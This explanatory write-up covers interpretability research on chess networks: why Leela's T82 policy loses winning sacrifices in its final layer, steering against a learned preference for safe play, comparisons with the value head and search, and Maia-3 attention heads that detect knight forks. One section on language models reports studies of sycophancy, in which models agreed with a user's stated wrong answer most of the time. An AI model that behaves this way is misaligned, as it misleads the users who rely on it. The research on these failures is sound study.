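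| Move | Probability at layer 10 | Probability at output | Change in opponent's threats | Change in own threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet king move | 0.2 | 0.7 | +30 | 0 |
| Knight sacrifice | 0.5 | 0.2 | −60 | +40 |
| Pawn capture | 0.3 | 0.1 | +10 | +20 |

At layer 10, the preference for reducing the opponent's threats is 0.2 × 30 − 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = −21, and it rises to +10 at the output. The preference for making threats falls from 26 to 10 between layer 10 and the output. Both changes come only from the probabilities, because the moves and their scores stay the same.

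The sacrifice scores −60 for the opponent's threats because Stockfish's term counts attacked and undefended pieces, and a pawn can now take the knight. The measure uses only the position right after the move, so a sacrifice that forces mate can look as dangerous as one that loses a knight for nothing.

Unlike a probe, concept preference depends only on the moves a layer favours. A layer can therefore score high for king safety without representing it, if the moves it favours happen to protect the king.

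### The shift in the later layers

Sandmann and colleagues computed these averages for 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, using all 93 Stockfish terms. In the early and middle layers, the policy favours moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. In the later layers, it increasingly favours moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Most of the 93 preferences fluctuate up to layer 5, hold steady from layer 6 to layer 10, and then rise or fall smoothly to the output. The shift towards safety happens mainly after layer 10.

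The network's playing strength also rises fastest in this phase. Strong players usually protect the king better than weak ones, so we would expect some shift towards safety even if the later layers only judged positions more accurately. The averages therefore can't separate better judgement from a general bias towards caution. They also come from ordinary positions rather than forgotten puzzles.

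The change in each term from layer to layer is more reliable than a comparison of levels between terms. Many Stockfish terms are zero in positions where they don't apply, which pulls their averages towards zero by different amounts, and Sandmann and colleagues warn against comparing absolute values between terms. The levels in the paper's plot of the four terms most closely related to safety are therefore weak evidence. In that plot, the aggressive terms start higher and all four end at similar values.

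### Steering against the preference

If the preference for safe play causes the loss of correct moves, weakening that preference should bring them back. Sandmann and colleagues tried to weaken it with steering, which adds a chosen direction to a network's activations to change its behaviour. They used gradients to find the direction. A gradient describes how much an output would change if each activation changed slightly, so it gives the direction that would raise the output fastest.

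For one Stockfish term and one layer, the procedure is as follows:

1. A program runs T82 on 10,000 positions from computer games, none of them chosen as puzzles. For each position, it computes the gradient of the full network's preference for the term with respect to the activations after the chosen layer.
2. It averages the gradients over all positions and all 64 squares. This gives one vector *g* of 768 numbers, based on 640,000 square vectors.
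3. It scales *g* to length 1, then multiplies it by the average length *N* of the layer's activation vectors and by a strength α.
4. It adds the result to the vector of every square and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

Each square's vector *h* therefore becomes

*h*′ = *h* + α · *N* · *g*/‖*g*‖

A positive α strengthens the preference and a negative α weakens it. In an invented two-dimensional example, *g* = (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. If the activations have an average length of 10 and α is −0.5, the program adds −0.5 × 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−3, −4) to the activations at every square.

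The added vector is the same for every square and every puzzle, so it carries no information about which piece to sacrifice or where in any particular puzzle. This makes the intervention much less specific than patching a single square with activations from another board.

The added vector is also large. At a strength of −0.5, it is half as long as a typical activation vector, whereas the best setting in Schut and colleagues' experiments with AlphaZero added a vector at most 1 percent as long. Gradients are accurate only for small changes, so a vector of this length may affect much more than the preference it was computed from.

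### Choosing a setting without overstating the effect

Sandmann and colleagues tried twelve strengths for each term and layer, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25, excluding zero. This gave more than 10,000 combinations, so the best one would look good partly by luck. They therefore randomly split the 10,000 test puzzles in half, chose the best strength on one half, and measured the solve rate on the other. They repeated this for 200 random splits and averaged the results.

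As a control, they put 50 random vectors through the same procedure. Any large change to the activations will reorder some moves, and a few of these changes will help by accident. The random vectors show how much improvement to expect from chance alone.

### Results for the safety-related terms

The largest improvement came from steering after layer 13, the penultimate layer, so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The solve rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between divisions. The larger network BT4 solves 93.5 percent without steering.

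Picking the best term and layer after seeing all the results could still exaggerate the effect. When Sandmann and colleagues also chose the term and layer using the first half of the puzzles, the rate on the second half was almost the same, at 92.3 percent. The chosen term was safety-related in all 200 divisions of the puzzles, and in 180 of them the choice was the opponent's threats at layer 13.

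The other three terms affected the solve rate as the hypothesis predicts. It rose when the network gave more weight to its own threats or to the vulnerability of the opponent's king, or less weight to the safety of its own king. Steering on either of the first two terms raised the solve rate at every layer, to at least 91.8 percent at the best layer. Steering on the safety of the player's own king had a weaker effect, limited to the last layers, and raised the solve rate to 90.9 percent at layer 13.

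Of the four terms, the one for protecting one's own king made the least difference, even though this is the most literal form of safe play. The results fit a prior against allowing threats, including threats to the player's pieces, better than one centered on the king.

Many of the remaining Stockfish terms also did better than the random vectors, but their effects were smaller and less consistent. Sandmann and colleagues think this is because terms for individual pieces correlate with the kinds of tactical move common in puzzles. Steering generally had the least effect in the middle layers.

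### Gains, losses and forgotten puzzles

To count individual puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues fixed one setting, in which they steered the opponent's threats at layer 13 with a strength of −0.5. The steered network solved 519 puzzles that T82 normally fails and failed 129, or about 1.5 percent, of those that T82 normally solves. The net gain was 390 puzzles.

This setting recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles in the test set. Sandmann and colleagues then applied it to a separate collection of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, after removing 53 that also appear in the test set. It recovered 71.7 percent of the rest. They had not used this collection to choose the setting, so the result is a good check on that choice.

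The higher rate probably reflects how the collection was built. It includes only puzzles in which T82 gives each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the earlier moves have been played, so the first move is the main obstacle. The collection also can't reveal any losses, because the network had already failed every puzzle in it. A change that made the network play worse overall could still recover many of these puzzles, so the recovery rate means little without the 129 losses from the general set.

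### Does steering undo the loss or add aggression?

The same setting also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that T82 had not solved at any layer, according to the logit lens. The published percentages imply that the test set contains about 450 forgotten puzzles and about 700 that no layer solves. Roughly 280 of the 519 puzzles gained were therefore forgotten ones, and 240 were puzzles that no layer had solved, so nearly half of the gain came from something other than recovering a solution that an earlier layer had ranked first.

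Some of the 240 may still be cases of the same problem, because the lens can miss a solution that an earlier layer has found, and a preference for safety could keep a move from ever ranking first. But a simpler explanation is that steering makes checks, captures and sacrifices more likely in general, and such moves are often correct in tactical puzzles.

Forgotten puzzles recovered at nearly twice the rate of the others, as expected if steering removed an obstacle to a solution the network had already found. However, a general push towards forcing moves could produce the same difference, because the correct move in a forgotten puzzle probably ranks higher before steering. Comparing puzzles in which the correct move has the same final probability would help separate these explanations. If forgotten puzzles still recovered more often, their earlier solutions would have an effect beyond that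 of the final probability.

Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles are adversarial by construction, since the winning move often conflicts with cautious habits. They computed the steering directions from ordinary games but used puzzles both to choose the steering strengths and to measure the results. A network that became more aggressive in every position would score better on such a test whether or not caution had caused its original mistakes.

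Steering can compensate for a problem without removing its cause. Suppose the last layer lowered the knight sacrifice's logit for a reason unrelated to safety, such as a poor estimate of how the line continues. A vector that raised the logits of all forcing moves could still make the sacrifice the model's top move again.

### Steering at layer 2

Steering near the start of the network, by giving more weight to the vulnerability of the opponent's king after layer 2, raised the solve rate on the full test set to 92.1 percent, close to the 92.5 percent of the best late setting. However, the network then failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved, compared with 129 under the late setting.

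This early steering recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. For these puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct move through the model's later layers, with and without steering. The two probabilities stayed close through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared only in the last layer. With steering, the last layer lowered the probability of the correct move in only 32 percent of the puzzles. The researchers conclude that early steering mostly keeps the last layer from overriding the correct move and does little to strengthen the solution in earlier layers.

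This is hard to explain if steering only helps the earlier layers find better moves. But the steering procedure may account for part of the pattern. The gradient comes from the full network's final policy preference, so the added vector is designed to change the output and need not change the intermediate readouts. A useful comparison would be to steer with gradients computed from the policy at layer 12. If that made the correct move more likely at layer 12 and the last layer made it less likely again, the case for a separate override at the end would be stronger.

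### Safety or a preference for certain kinds of move

The network might favour quiet moves over captures and checks regardless of danger. In 98.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a Stockfish term that happened to mark such moves could steer the network well even if a preference for safety did not cause the loss.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore measured how closely each term tracks four kinds of move: captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. They compared the correct first move and the network's eight most probable moves in each position. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a random move of one kind has a higher change in the term than a random move of another kind, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the term doesn't distinguish the two groups, while 0 or 1 means it separates them perfectly. As a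 check on the method, they confirmed that the material term separates captures from other moves almost perfectly.

Each term's score was its largest distance from 0.5 across the four kinds. Across the 31 terms, counting variants for different phases of the game as one term, higher scores correlated moderately with better steering. The rank correlation was 0.45 with the share of forgotten puzzles recovered at layer 13, and 0.37 with the best solve rate at any layer.

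A line fitted to the 27 terms outside the safety group predicts how well a term should steer, given how closely it tracks a kind of move. Both threat terms and the vulnerability of the opponent's king steered better than predicted, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other terms. The opponent's threats exceeded the prediction by the most of any term. The player's own king safety steered only slightly better than predicted.

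So tracking a single kind of move doesn't explain the whole effect. But each term's score is based only on the kind of move it tracks best, so a term that moderately favours all of captures, checks and sacrifices would get a modest score even though it could be very effective on puzzles. The opponent's threats may be such a term, because leaving a piece open to capture directly increases them.

A stricter test would replace the Stockfish term with the total probability of all checks, or of all captures, and keep the rest of the steering procedure the same. If the resulting vectors recovered as many forgotten puzzles as the original ones, the explanation would not need to include a preference for safe play.

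Part of the dispute is over what counts as safe play. Sandmann and colleagues include avoiding sacrifices, preserving material and preferring quiet moves, so a plain bias towards quiet moves would confirm their hypothesis rather than be an alternative to it. The evidence for this broad hypothesis is fairly good, but it is weaker for the narrower claim that T82 rejects sacrifices because it represents them as dangerous.

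### What a direct test would need

Sandmann and colleagues say they cannot explain precisely how the network implements the preference. They have not identified a circuit, meaning a set of attention heads or feed-forward units, that computes the preference and lowers the sacrifice's logit. They also ran the steering experiments only on T82, although they found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks.

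The last feed-forward step is the obvious place to look, because in most forgotten puzzles the readout still ranks the correct move first just before it. Researchers could remove only the part of that step's output that lies along the safety direction. This would remove a suspected cause, whereas steering offsets it. If the sacrifices then stayed in first place, and removing an equally large part along a random direction had no such effect, there would be much stronger evidence that a preference for safe play causes the loss.

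The effect of steering on ordinary play is also unknown, because Sandmann and colleagues tested the steered network only on puzzles. If their hypothesis is right, steering should lower the network's rating, since a preference for safe play that is right in most positions should help in most games. The drop could be large, because the last layer, where most of the correct moves disappear, also adds more playing strength than any other layer. BT4 also became a much weaker player after fine-tuning on puzzles.

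The tournament already set up for the layer readouts would be enough to measure how steering T82 away from safe play affects its rating. A clear drop would support the idea that preferring safe play is a good general habit that fails in rare positions. If the steered network played as well or better, T82 would be too cautious, and it would be harder to argue that the network learned the preference because safe play usually helps.

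### Similar results in language models

Sandmann and colleagues compare forgotten puzzles with two findings from language models, the first of which fits better. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave older models such as GPT-J prompts with wrongly labelled examples, which the models tended to imitate. Switching off all layers of GPT-J after the 16th raised its average accuracy on 14 classification tasks from 37 to 48 percent. Switching off only the late attention heads helped just as much, while switching off only the late feed-forward steps hardly helped. In Leela, by contrast, most of the forgotten solutions survive the last attention step. The second finding is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that seven models agreed with a stated wrong answer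 63.7 percent of the time on average. When the prompt contained the opinion, the wrong answer pulled ahead at about layer 19 in the Llama model they examined most closely, but the correct answer had never gained a strong lead. The opinion seems to keep the correct answer from emerging, whereas in a forgotten puzzle the correct move ranks first and then loses its place. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reproduces the late divergence but argues that the logit lens alone can't establish where or how the opinion acts, because a model can store the opinion earlier in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

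## Comparing the policy's choice with the value head and with search

T82's policy learns to predict how a search divides its visits among the legal moves. Missing a sacrifice is a chess mistake, but the policy has failed to predict its training target only if the search finds the sacrifice. If the search also neglects it, a low probability is the correct prediction. Sandmann and colleagues checked which was the case by running the search on their forgotten puzzles, and they also compared the policy with the value head.

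### The value head before and after the sacrifice

For each of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues had the value head evaluate the position after the correct move and the position after the policy's top-ranked move. In 97.0 percent of the puzzles, the value head gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move.

The two heads worked on different inputs, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. The policy head received only the puzzle position, while the value head evaluated the board after the move, where the winning line is one move shorter.

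On the same input, the two heads agree. The table gives the value head's average predictions, all from the player's side.

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Win after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

In the forgotten puzzles, the value head assigns a higher probability to a loss than to a win before the correct move is played. Its estimated chance of winning rises by 54 percentage points after the move, compared with 26 points in the solved puzzles.

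This helps explain why T82 solved more puzzles with its value head than with its policy in the tests by Ruoss and colleagues. Scoring every legal move with the value head amounts to a search one move deep. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) estimates that the value head is typically about 150 Elo stronger than the policy on puzzles, but slower.

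### A one-step consistency check

If the value head rates a forgotten position as poor, why does it still give the player a 21.6 percent chance of winning? Sandmann and colleagues answered this with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a position to the values of the positions that follow it:

V(*s*) = Σ π(*m*) · V(*s* after *m*)

Here π(*m*) is the policy's probability for move *m*, and V is the chance of winning for the player to move in *s*. The chance of winning now should equal the average chance after each move, weighted by the probability of choosing that move. Training does not enforce this equation directly, so checking it tests whether the two heads are consistent.

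For the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side is 23.0 percent, close to the direct reading of 21.6 percent. Sandmann and colleagues then used Stockfish to sort the moves and find where the 23.0 percent comes from.

| Stockfish's evaluation of the move | Policy's probability | Chance of winning after it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct move | 16.9% | 75.7% | 12.8 points |
| Another winning move | 0.7% | 47.0% | 0.3 points |
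| Slightly better for the player | 8.4% | 36.4% | 3.1 points |
| About equal | 28.3% | 15.3% | 4.3 points |
| Slightly better for the opponent | 18.7% | 8.4% | 1.6 points |
| Losing | 27.0% | 3.3% | 0.9 points |

The correct move accounts for more than half of the predicted chance of winning, although the policy gives it an average probability of only 16.9 percent. The value head's low estimate is therefore about what one would expect if the player chose moves from T82's policy.

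The table also shows that the policy gives, on average, 27 percent of its probability to moves that Stockfish rates as losing by more than two pawns. The quiet alternatives to a sacrifice may look cautious, but many of them are bad moves, so the policy isn't necessarily playing safe when it prefers them.

The match is weaker for other outcomes. The direct reading puts draws 6.2 points higher than the one-step average does on forgotten puzzles, and 8.0 points higher on solved puzzles. The figures are averages over thousands of positions, so the two sides of the equation could differ widely in individual puzzles.

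### How the search divides its visits

For every move *m* in a position, Leela's search stores the policy's probability P(*m*), the number of visits so far N(*m*), and the average evaluation Q(*m*) of the positions reached through that move. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* gives the simplest form of an evaluation as the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so it lies between −1 and 1. On each visit, the search follows the move with the highest score:

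score(*m*) = Q(*m*) + *c* · P(*m*) · √N / (1 + N(*m*))

N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and *c* sets how much weight unexplored moves get. The second term falls when the search visits the move and rises slowly when it visits others. It rises more slowly when P(*m*) is low, so the search takes longer to visit a sacrifice with a low probability. A move without visits has no average evaluation, so Leela uses a value somewhat below the current average for the position. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

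Suppose a position has only two legal moves, a quiet king move and a sacrifice. The king move has an evaluation of 0.1. The search evaluates the sacrifice at −0.2 before first visiting it and at 0.5 once it has. Let *c* be 1.5, and suppose later visits don't change either evaluation.

| Policy's probability for the sacrifice | Visits to the king move before the first visit to the sacrifice | Total visits when the sacrifice takes the lead |
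|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 35 |
| 5% | 46 | 93 |
| 2% | 185 | 371 |

If the policy gives the sacrifice a probability of 2 percent, the sacrifice's score after 185 visits to the king move is −0.2 + 1.5 × 0.02 × √185 = 0.208. The king move's score has fallen to 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.98 × √185 / 186 = 0.207, so the next visit goes to the sacrifice. Because its evaluation is high, the sacrifice then receives every visit until it has 186 to the king move's 185. An engine limited to 100 visits would play the king move, and one limited to 800 would play the sacrifice.

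Leela shortens such delays by flattening the policy before it searches. It divides the logits by a temperature, which is 1.359 by default. In this example, the default would raise the sacrifice's probability from 2 to 5.4 percent and reduce the delay to fewer than 46 visits.

The example depends on a favourable evaluation at the first visit. If the value head rated the position after the sacrifice at −0.3, the search would not visit the sacrifice a second time until it had made about 900 visits in total. In the knight example, a low rating would matter little once the search reached the move, because Black has only one legal reply. The third visit to the knight's move could therefore reach the rook's mate, which the search scores as a certain win without using the network.

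### When the value head also misjudges the sacrifice

In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) examined a much harder case, a composed endgame known as Plaskett's Puzzle. In the corrected version, White can force mate starting with a knight check, but it takes 29 moves, counting both sides. Along the way, White leaves the knight open to capture while already behind in material.

An older Leela network gave the winning check a probability of 7.40 percent and a different knight move 15.75 percent. The engine searched 60 million positions and never found the mate. It spent 92.4 percent of that search on the other knight move and 0.36 percent, or about 216,000 positions, on the winning check.

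The policy favoured the wrong move by only about two to one, which can't explain a difference of more than 250 to one in search effort. The evaluations must have mattered more. Leela rated every move as losing, and the benefit of the sacrifice appears only near the end of the line. Maharaj and colleagues add that when all moves look lost, Leela favours the one it predicts will prolong the game. Their 2021 preprint of the study reports that Leela found the mate after they played the first move for it, but needed to search 5.5 million positions.

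Search can therefore correct a low policy probability with fairly little computation if the value head rates the position after the sacrifice as good. T82's value head does so in most forgotten puzzles, where its estimated chance of winning after the correct move averages 75.6 percent.

### The training target on forgotten puzzles

To find out what target the policy would have received on these puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with the settings of the Leela run that produced T82's training data. Unlike the normal engine, the search with these settings mixes random noise into the policy's probabilities for the first move and treats unvisited first moves as certain wins, so that each gets at least one visit. It also stops when further visits hardly change the distribution, which happened after a median of 861 visits on the forgotten puzzles.

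The table compares the resulting target with the policy at the output and with the logit lens reading at the penultimate layer. A lower cross-entropy means a closer match to the target.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of visits on the correct move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Correct move has the most visits | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Median probability of the correct move, penultimate layer | 26.2% | 46.9% |
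| Median probability of the correct move, final layer | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Cross-entropy, penultimate layer | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Cross-entropy, final layer | 2.223 | 0.523 |
| Penultimate layer closer to the target | 77.5% | 7.3% |

The target favors the sacrifice almost as clearly on the forgotten puzzles as on the solved ones, so a policy that matched it would play the sacrifice in nearly every case. The final layer moves the policy away from the target in 77.5 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and Sandmann and colleagues therefore conclude that the failure comes from the network rather than the objective.

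The search missed the correct move in only 49 forgotten puzzles. Stockfish confirmed that the correct move wins in all 49. In most, the value head rated the position after that move as losing, so the search gave it few visits, much as in Plaskett's Puzzle.

The 93.1 percent figure is a reconstruction of the target, because Sandmann and colleagues searched with T82 itself, while Jenner and colleagues say that T82 learned from the searches of an earlier Leela network. That earlier network might have found some sacrifices more slowly, but the margin is wide enough that a somewhat weaker search would probably still have favoured the correct move in most puzzles.

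The way the researchers chose the puzzles biases the comparison between the two layers. The final layer fails every forgotten puzzle by definition, which gives the earlier layers an advantage. The solved puzzles favour the final layer in the same way. The 77.5 percent figure applies only to forgotten puzzles, so it doesn't measure how often the final layer does harm in general.

The value head is consistent with the policy, but both seem to misjudge the position before the sacrifice. The value head is trained on the results of games in which the engine searches before every move, and such an engine would usually play the sacrifice if it reached a forgotten position. If the search's visit shares replace the policy's probabilities in the Bellman equation, the correct move alone contributes about 70 percentage points to the chance of winning (0.931 × 75.6), far more than the value head's total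 estimate of 21.6 percent.

This suggests a broader failure than a bias in move selection. Either the layers do not pass the result of the look-ahead on to the value head, or the final layer suppresses it for both heads. Applying the value head to the penultimate layer's output could help decide between these. If this gave a much higher chance of winning than the final layer's output does, the final layer would be affecting the evaluation as well as the ranking of moves.

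### How much search it takes to recover the sacrifice

In a second experiment, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela with its normal settings and limited the number of positions, or nodes, it could evaluate. They compared a version using T82's ordinary policy with one using the policy read from the penultimate layer. Both used the full network's value head. They counted a puzzle as solved if the engine played the correct first move.

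| Nodes | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, penultimate layer | Solved, final layer | Solved, penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | >99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | >99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

With one node, the engine plays the policy's top move, so by definition the ordinary policy scores 0 percent on the forgotten puzzles and 100 percent on the solved ones. With eight nodes, the engine recovers more than half of the forgotten puzzles. The final layer slows this recovery, but its disadvantage shrinks from 21.6 points at 8 nodes to 0.2 points at 2,048. The final layer helps on the solved puzzles, but almost all of that benefit disappears by 32 nodes.

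Across the two groups combined, the ordinary policy solves about 1,700 more of the 32,249 puzzles than the penultimate policy with one node, but the penultimate policy solves about 1,500 more with eight nodes. A little search corrects most of the penultimate layer's mistakes on the solved puzzles, but not the final layer's mistakes on the forgotten ones. These are all tactical puzzles, so the penultimate policy would not necessarily make a better engine in complete games.

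Some of the penultimate layer's advantage may also come from its flatter policy. On the solved puzzles, it gives the correct move a median probability of 46.9 percent, compared with 79.5 percent at the output. A flatter policy leads the search to try more moves, which helps when the top move is wrong. Raising the temperature of the ordinary policy would also flatten it, without removing the final layer. If that recovered the forgotten puzzles just as quickly, the table would provide little evidence about the final layer's preference for quiet moves.

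The training search solves 99.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, slightly more than the 97.8 percent the normal engine solves at a similar length of 800 nodes. One likely reason is that the training search visits every first move at least once. In the invented example, this rule would remove the wait of 185 visits.

### Why a useful preference can cost these positions

Suppose a stronger preference for safe moves lowers the training loss by 0.05 in each of 99 positions and raises it by 1 in a single position with a winning sacrifice. The average loss still falls by about 0.04, so training would strengthen the preference even though the sacrifice is the target move in that one position.

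The measured losses also show that the final layer brings the policy closer to the target on average. Across the forgotten and solved puzzles combined, the average cross-entropy falls from 1.21 at the penultimate layer to 0.98 at the output, even though more than a quarter of these puzzles are forgotten ones. The final layer also added 598 rating points in the layer tournament. Part of both gains may come from converting the activations into a form that the policy head can use, which is unrelated to safe play.

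A network with enough capacity could learn both to prefer safe moves and to recognise when to give up a piece, but it needs examples of those exceptions. Sandmann and colleagues think the forgotten positions most likely never occurred in training, because the puzzles come from human games on Lichess, while T82's training positions come from Leela playing itself. The 93.1 percent target is what T82 would have received if the positions had come up. Without them, T82 had to generalise from other positions, and may have carried over a preference for safe moves that was right in most of those.

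Similar sacrifices probably occurred in self-play, so a lack of examples may not be the whole explanation. Researchers could add search results for some of the forgotten positions to the training data and test the network on the others. If it learned the new sacrifices and kept its playing strength, too few examples would be the likely cause. If it became weaker elsewhere, its fifteen layers may lack the capacity to handle both the rule and its exceptions.

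Sandmann and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to correct in language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning. These models sample several complete chains of reasoning, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If a correct chain has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 16 contains it less than 2 percent of the time, and without it training has no success to reinforce. Leela's search has an advantage because a single visit to a neglected move can return a high evaluation and attract more visits. This comparison is based on how the two methods work, and the chess experiments do not test it.

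## How attention heads detect forks at different skill settings

Leela's network has no setting for skill, so experiments on it cover only one level of play. Maia-3, a family of transformers that Monroe and colleagues trained to predict human moves, takes both players' ratings as input, so researchers can raise or lower the rating without changing the network's weights. Litman used this to measure how the contributions of individual attention heads to forks, sacrifices and other moves change with the rating.

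### The rating input

The training games were Lichess blitz games played between January 2023 and July 2025, sampled so that all skill levels were about equally common. The largest version of Maia-3, with 79 million parameters, correctly predicts 57.1 percent of the moves in a test set of 884,049 positions from human games. The versions with 23 and 5 million parameters reach 56.6 and 55.4 percent. All three have eight layers, numbered 0 to 7.

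A rating *k* enters the network as a vector of 128 numbers, which is a mixture of two learned vectors:

e_*k* = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − *k*)/5000

The weak vector corresponds to a rating of 0 and the strong vector to a rating of 5000. At 700, the weak vector's weight, γ, is 4300/5000, or 0.86, and the strong vector's weight is 0.14. At 2500, both weights are 0.5. Going from 700 to 2500 therefore covers 36 percent of the straight line between the two vectors. The input for each of the 64 squares includes one mixed vector for each player.

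A low probability for a winning move means something different in Maia-3 than in Leela. If most players rated 700 miss a winning sacrifice, Maia-3 should give it a low probability at the 700 setting.

### Why a knight fork needs no sacrifice

Litman mostly studied one tactic, a fork in which a knight attacks the enemy king and queen at once. If Black's king is on g8 and the queen on d7, a white knight that lands on f6 attacks both. Black has to answer the check, and the knight then takes the queen. The fork is a forcing move, like the knight's move to g6 in the mating example, but White gives up nothing if Black can't safely take the knight. Litman's selection rules include only forks where Black can't safely take it, and they exclude forks that begin with a capture.

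A network can recognise a fork from the arrangement of the pieces alone. Experiments on forks can therefore show how it detects a forcing move, but they do not test the look-ahead that might justify a sacrifice.

### One head in layer 5

Litman, who described the work in three LessWrong posts, began with the smallest version of Maia-3, set to a rating of 2700. Litman applied the logit lens after each attention and feed-forward step and recorded where the logit of a forking move first passed a fixed threshold. In about 92 percent of 500 forks, this happened right after the attention step of layer 5.

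The same could be true of any good move or any knight move. Litman tested this in *Fork around and find out part 2* (2026) by editing the boards to remove the check, the attack on the queen, or both.

| Move | Share that first pass the threshold at layer 5's attention step |
|---|---|
| Knight fork (check and attack on the queen) | 92% |
| Same knight move, queen removed (check only) | 70% |
| Same knight move, king moved away (attack on the queen only) | 32% |
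| Same knight move, neither check nor attack on the queen | 6% |
| Second-best move on the original board | 18% |

Layer 5 is unlikely to be simply where good moves become readable, because the figure for second-best moves is low. With the queen removed, the check was the network's top move in only 34 percent of the positions, yet it still passed the threshold at layer 5 about twice as often. Litman tentatively concluded that the network resolves forcing moves at this attention step, and that the attack on the queen adds to the effect of the check.

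To test whether the two parts simply add up, Litman calculated an interaction term from the logits on the four boards:

interaction = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

In a hypothetical example, the logits are 8 for a knight fork of king and queen, 5 for a knight move that only gives check, 4 for one that only attacks the queen, and 1 for one that does neither. The check adds 4 and the attack on the queen adds 3, which together account for the fork's logit, so the interaction is 8 − 5 − 4 + 1 = 0. A positive interaction would mean that the network scores the fork higher than these two effects combined. The measured interaction stayed near zero through most of the network and reached about 1.5 logits only at the end.

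Litman then ablated the heads of layer 5 one at a time by subtracting each head's output. Without head 5, the fork's logit fell by 2.94 on average, and the fork dropped from first place in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any other head in the layer changed the logit by at most 0.14 and dropped the fork from first place in at most 11 positions.

The post's subtitle is "One Head does the Summing", but the ablation and the interaction term are separate results. To show that head 5 does the adding, Litman would also need to ablate it on the edited boards and test whether its effects on the check and on the attack add up to its effect on the fork. Head 5 may simply be responding to knight moves, since the move studied in every position was a knight move and the geometric part of the head's attention closely matches the way a knight moves.

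### A head that suppresses aimless knight moves

*Fork around and find out part 3* (2026) tested head 5 on other moves and changed the interpretation. The table shows how ablating the head changes a move's logit. A negative number means the head normally supports the move, and a positive number means the head normally suppresses it.

| Move | Change in logit without head 5 |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | −2.78 |
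| Good knight move that makes a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good quiet knight move | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move that makes a real threat | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | +0.78 |
| Knight attack on a queen without a real threat | +0.56 |
| Knight attack on a rook without a real threat | +0.13 |
| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |

(The figure for knight forks differs slightly from the 2.94 in the previous post.) Ablating the head hardly changes the logit for pawn forks, which suggests that it doesn't detect forks in general. It also doesn't support every knight move that attacks something, because it suppresses attacks on a queen that achieve nothing. Litman calls it a "knight auditor" that raises the logits of useful knight moves and lowers those of pointless ones.

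The definitions of good and bad moves weaken this conclusion. A good move is the network's own top choice, and a bad one ranks tenth or lower with a probability of at most 2 percent. Any head that strongly lowers a move's logit makes that move more likely to count as bad, so some of the pattern would appear even if the head did not detect move quality. Labels from Stockfish would avoid this problem. The difference between bad quiet moves and bad attacks is harder to explain this way, since both groups met the same rank and probability limits.

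This head works against quiet knight moves that the network already ranks low, whereas Sandmann and colleagues suspect that Leela prefers quiet moves. But it is only one head in a much smaller network, and it also supports good quiet moves.

### The causal centre of mass

The posts covered only high ratings. In a preprint from September 2026, Litman asked whether the contributions of the heads change with the rating, using the 23-million-parameter version, which has 16 heads in each layer. The preprint summarises them in a single number, the causal centre of mass. To calculate it for one move, a program ablates each of the 128 heads in turn and records the absolute change in the move's logit. It then averages the layer numbers, weighting each head's layer by its change:

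centre of mass = Σ (layer × absolute change) / Σ (absolute change)

The table uses invented numbers for a network in which only three heads matter.

| Head's layer | Change at 700 | Change at 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Centre of mass | 3.40 | 4.75 |

At 700, the centre is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.1)/1.0 = 3.4. At 2500, it is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 1.2 + 7 × 0.6)/2.4 = 4.75. The centre moves 1.35 layers deeper although the head in layer 2 contributes as much as before. If all three changes had doubled, the centre would have stayed at 3.4, because the measure describes where the effects are, not how large they are overall. It also doesn't distinguish a head that suppresses a move from one that supports it.

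### Deeper heads matter more at higher ratings

Litman collected 500 forks of king and queen by each of four pieces from Lichess games and repeated the ablations at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. The fork columns below include only positions in which the fork was the network's top move at every rating. The last two columns come from the same collections but give results for the network's most probable move other than the fork and its most probable blunder (a move that leaves a piece free to take). All numbers are shifts in layers.

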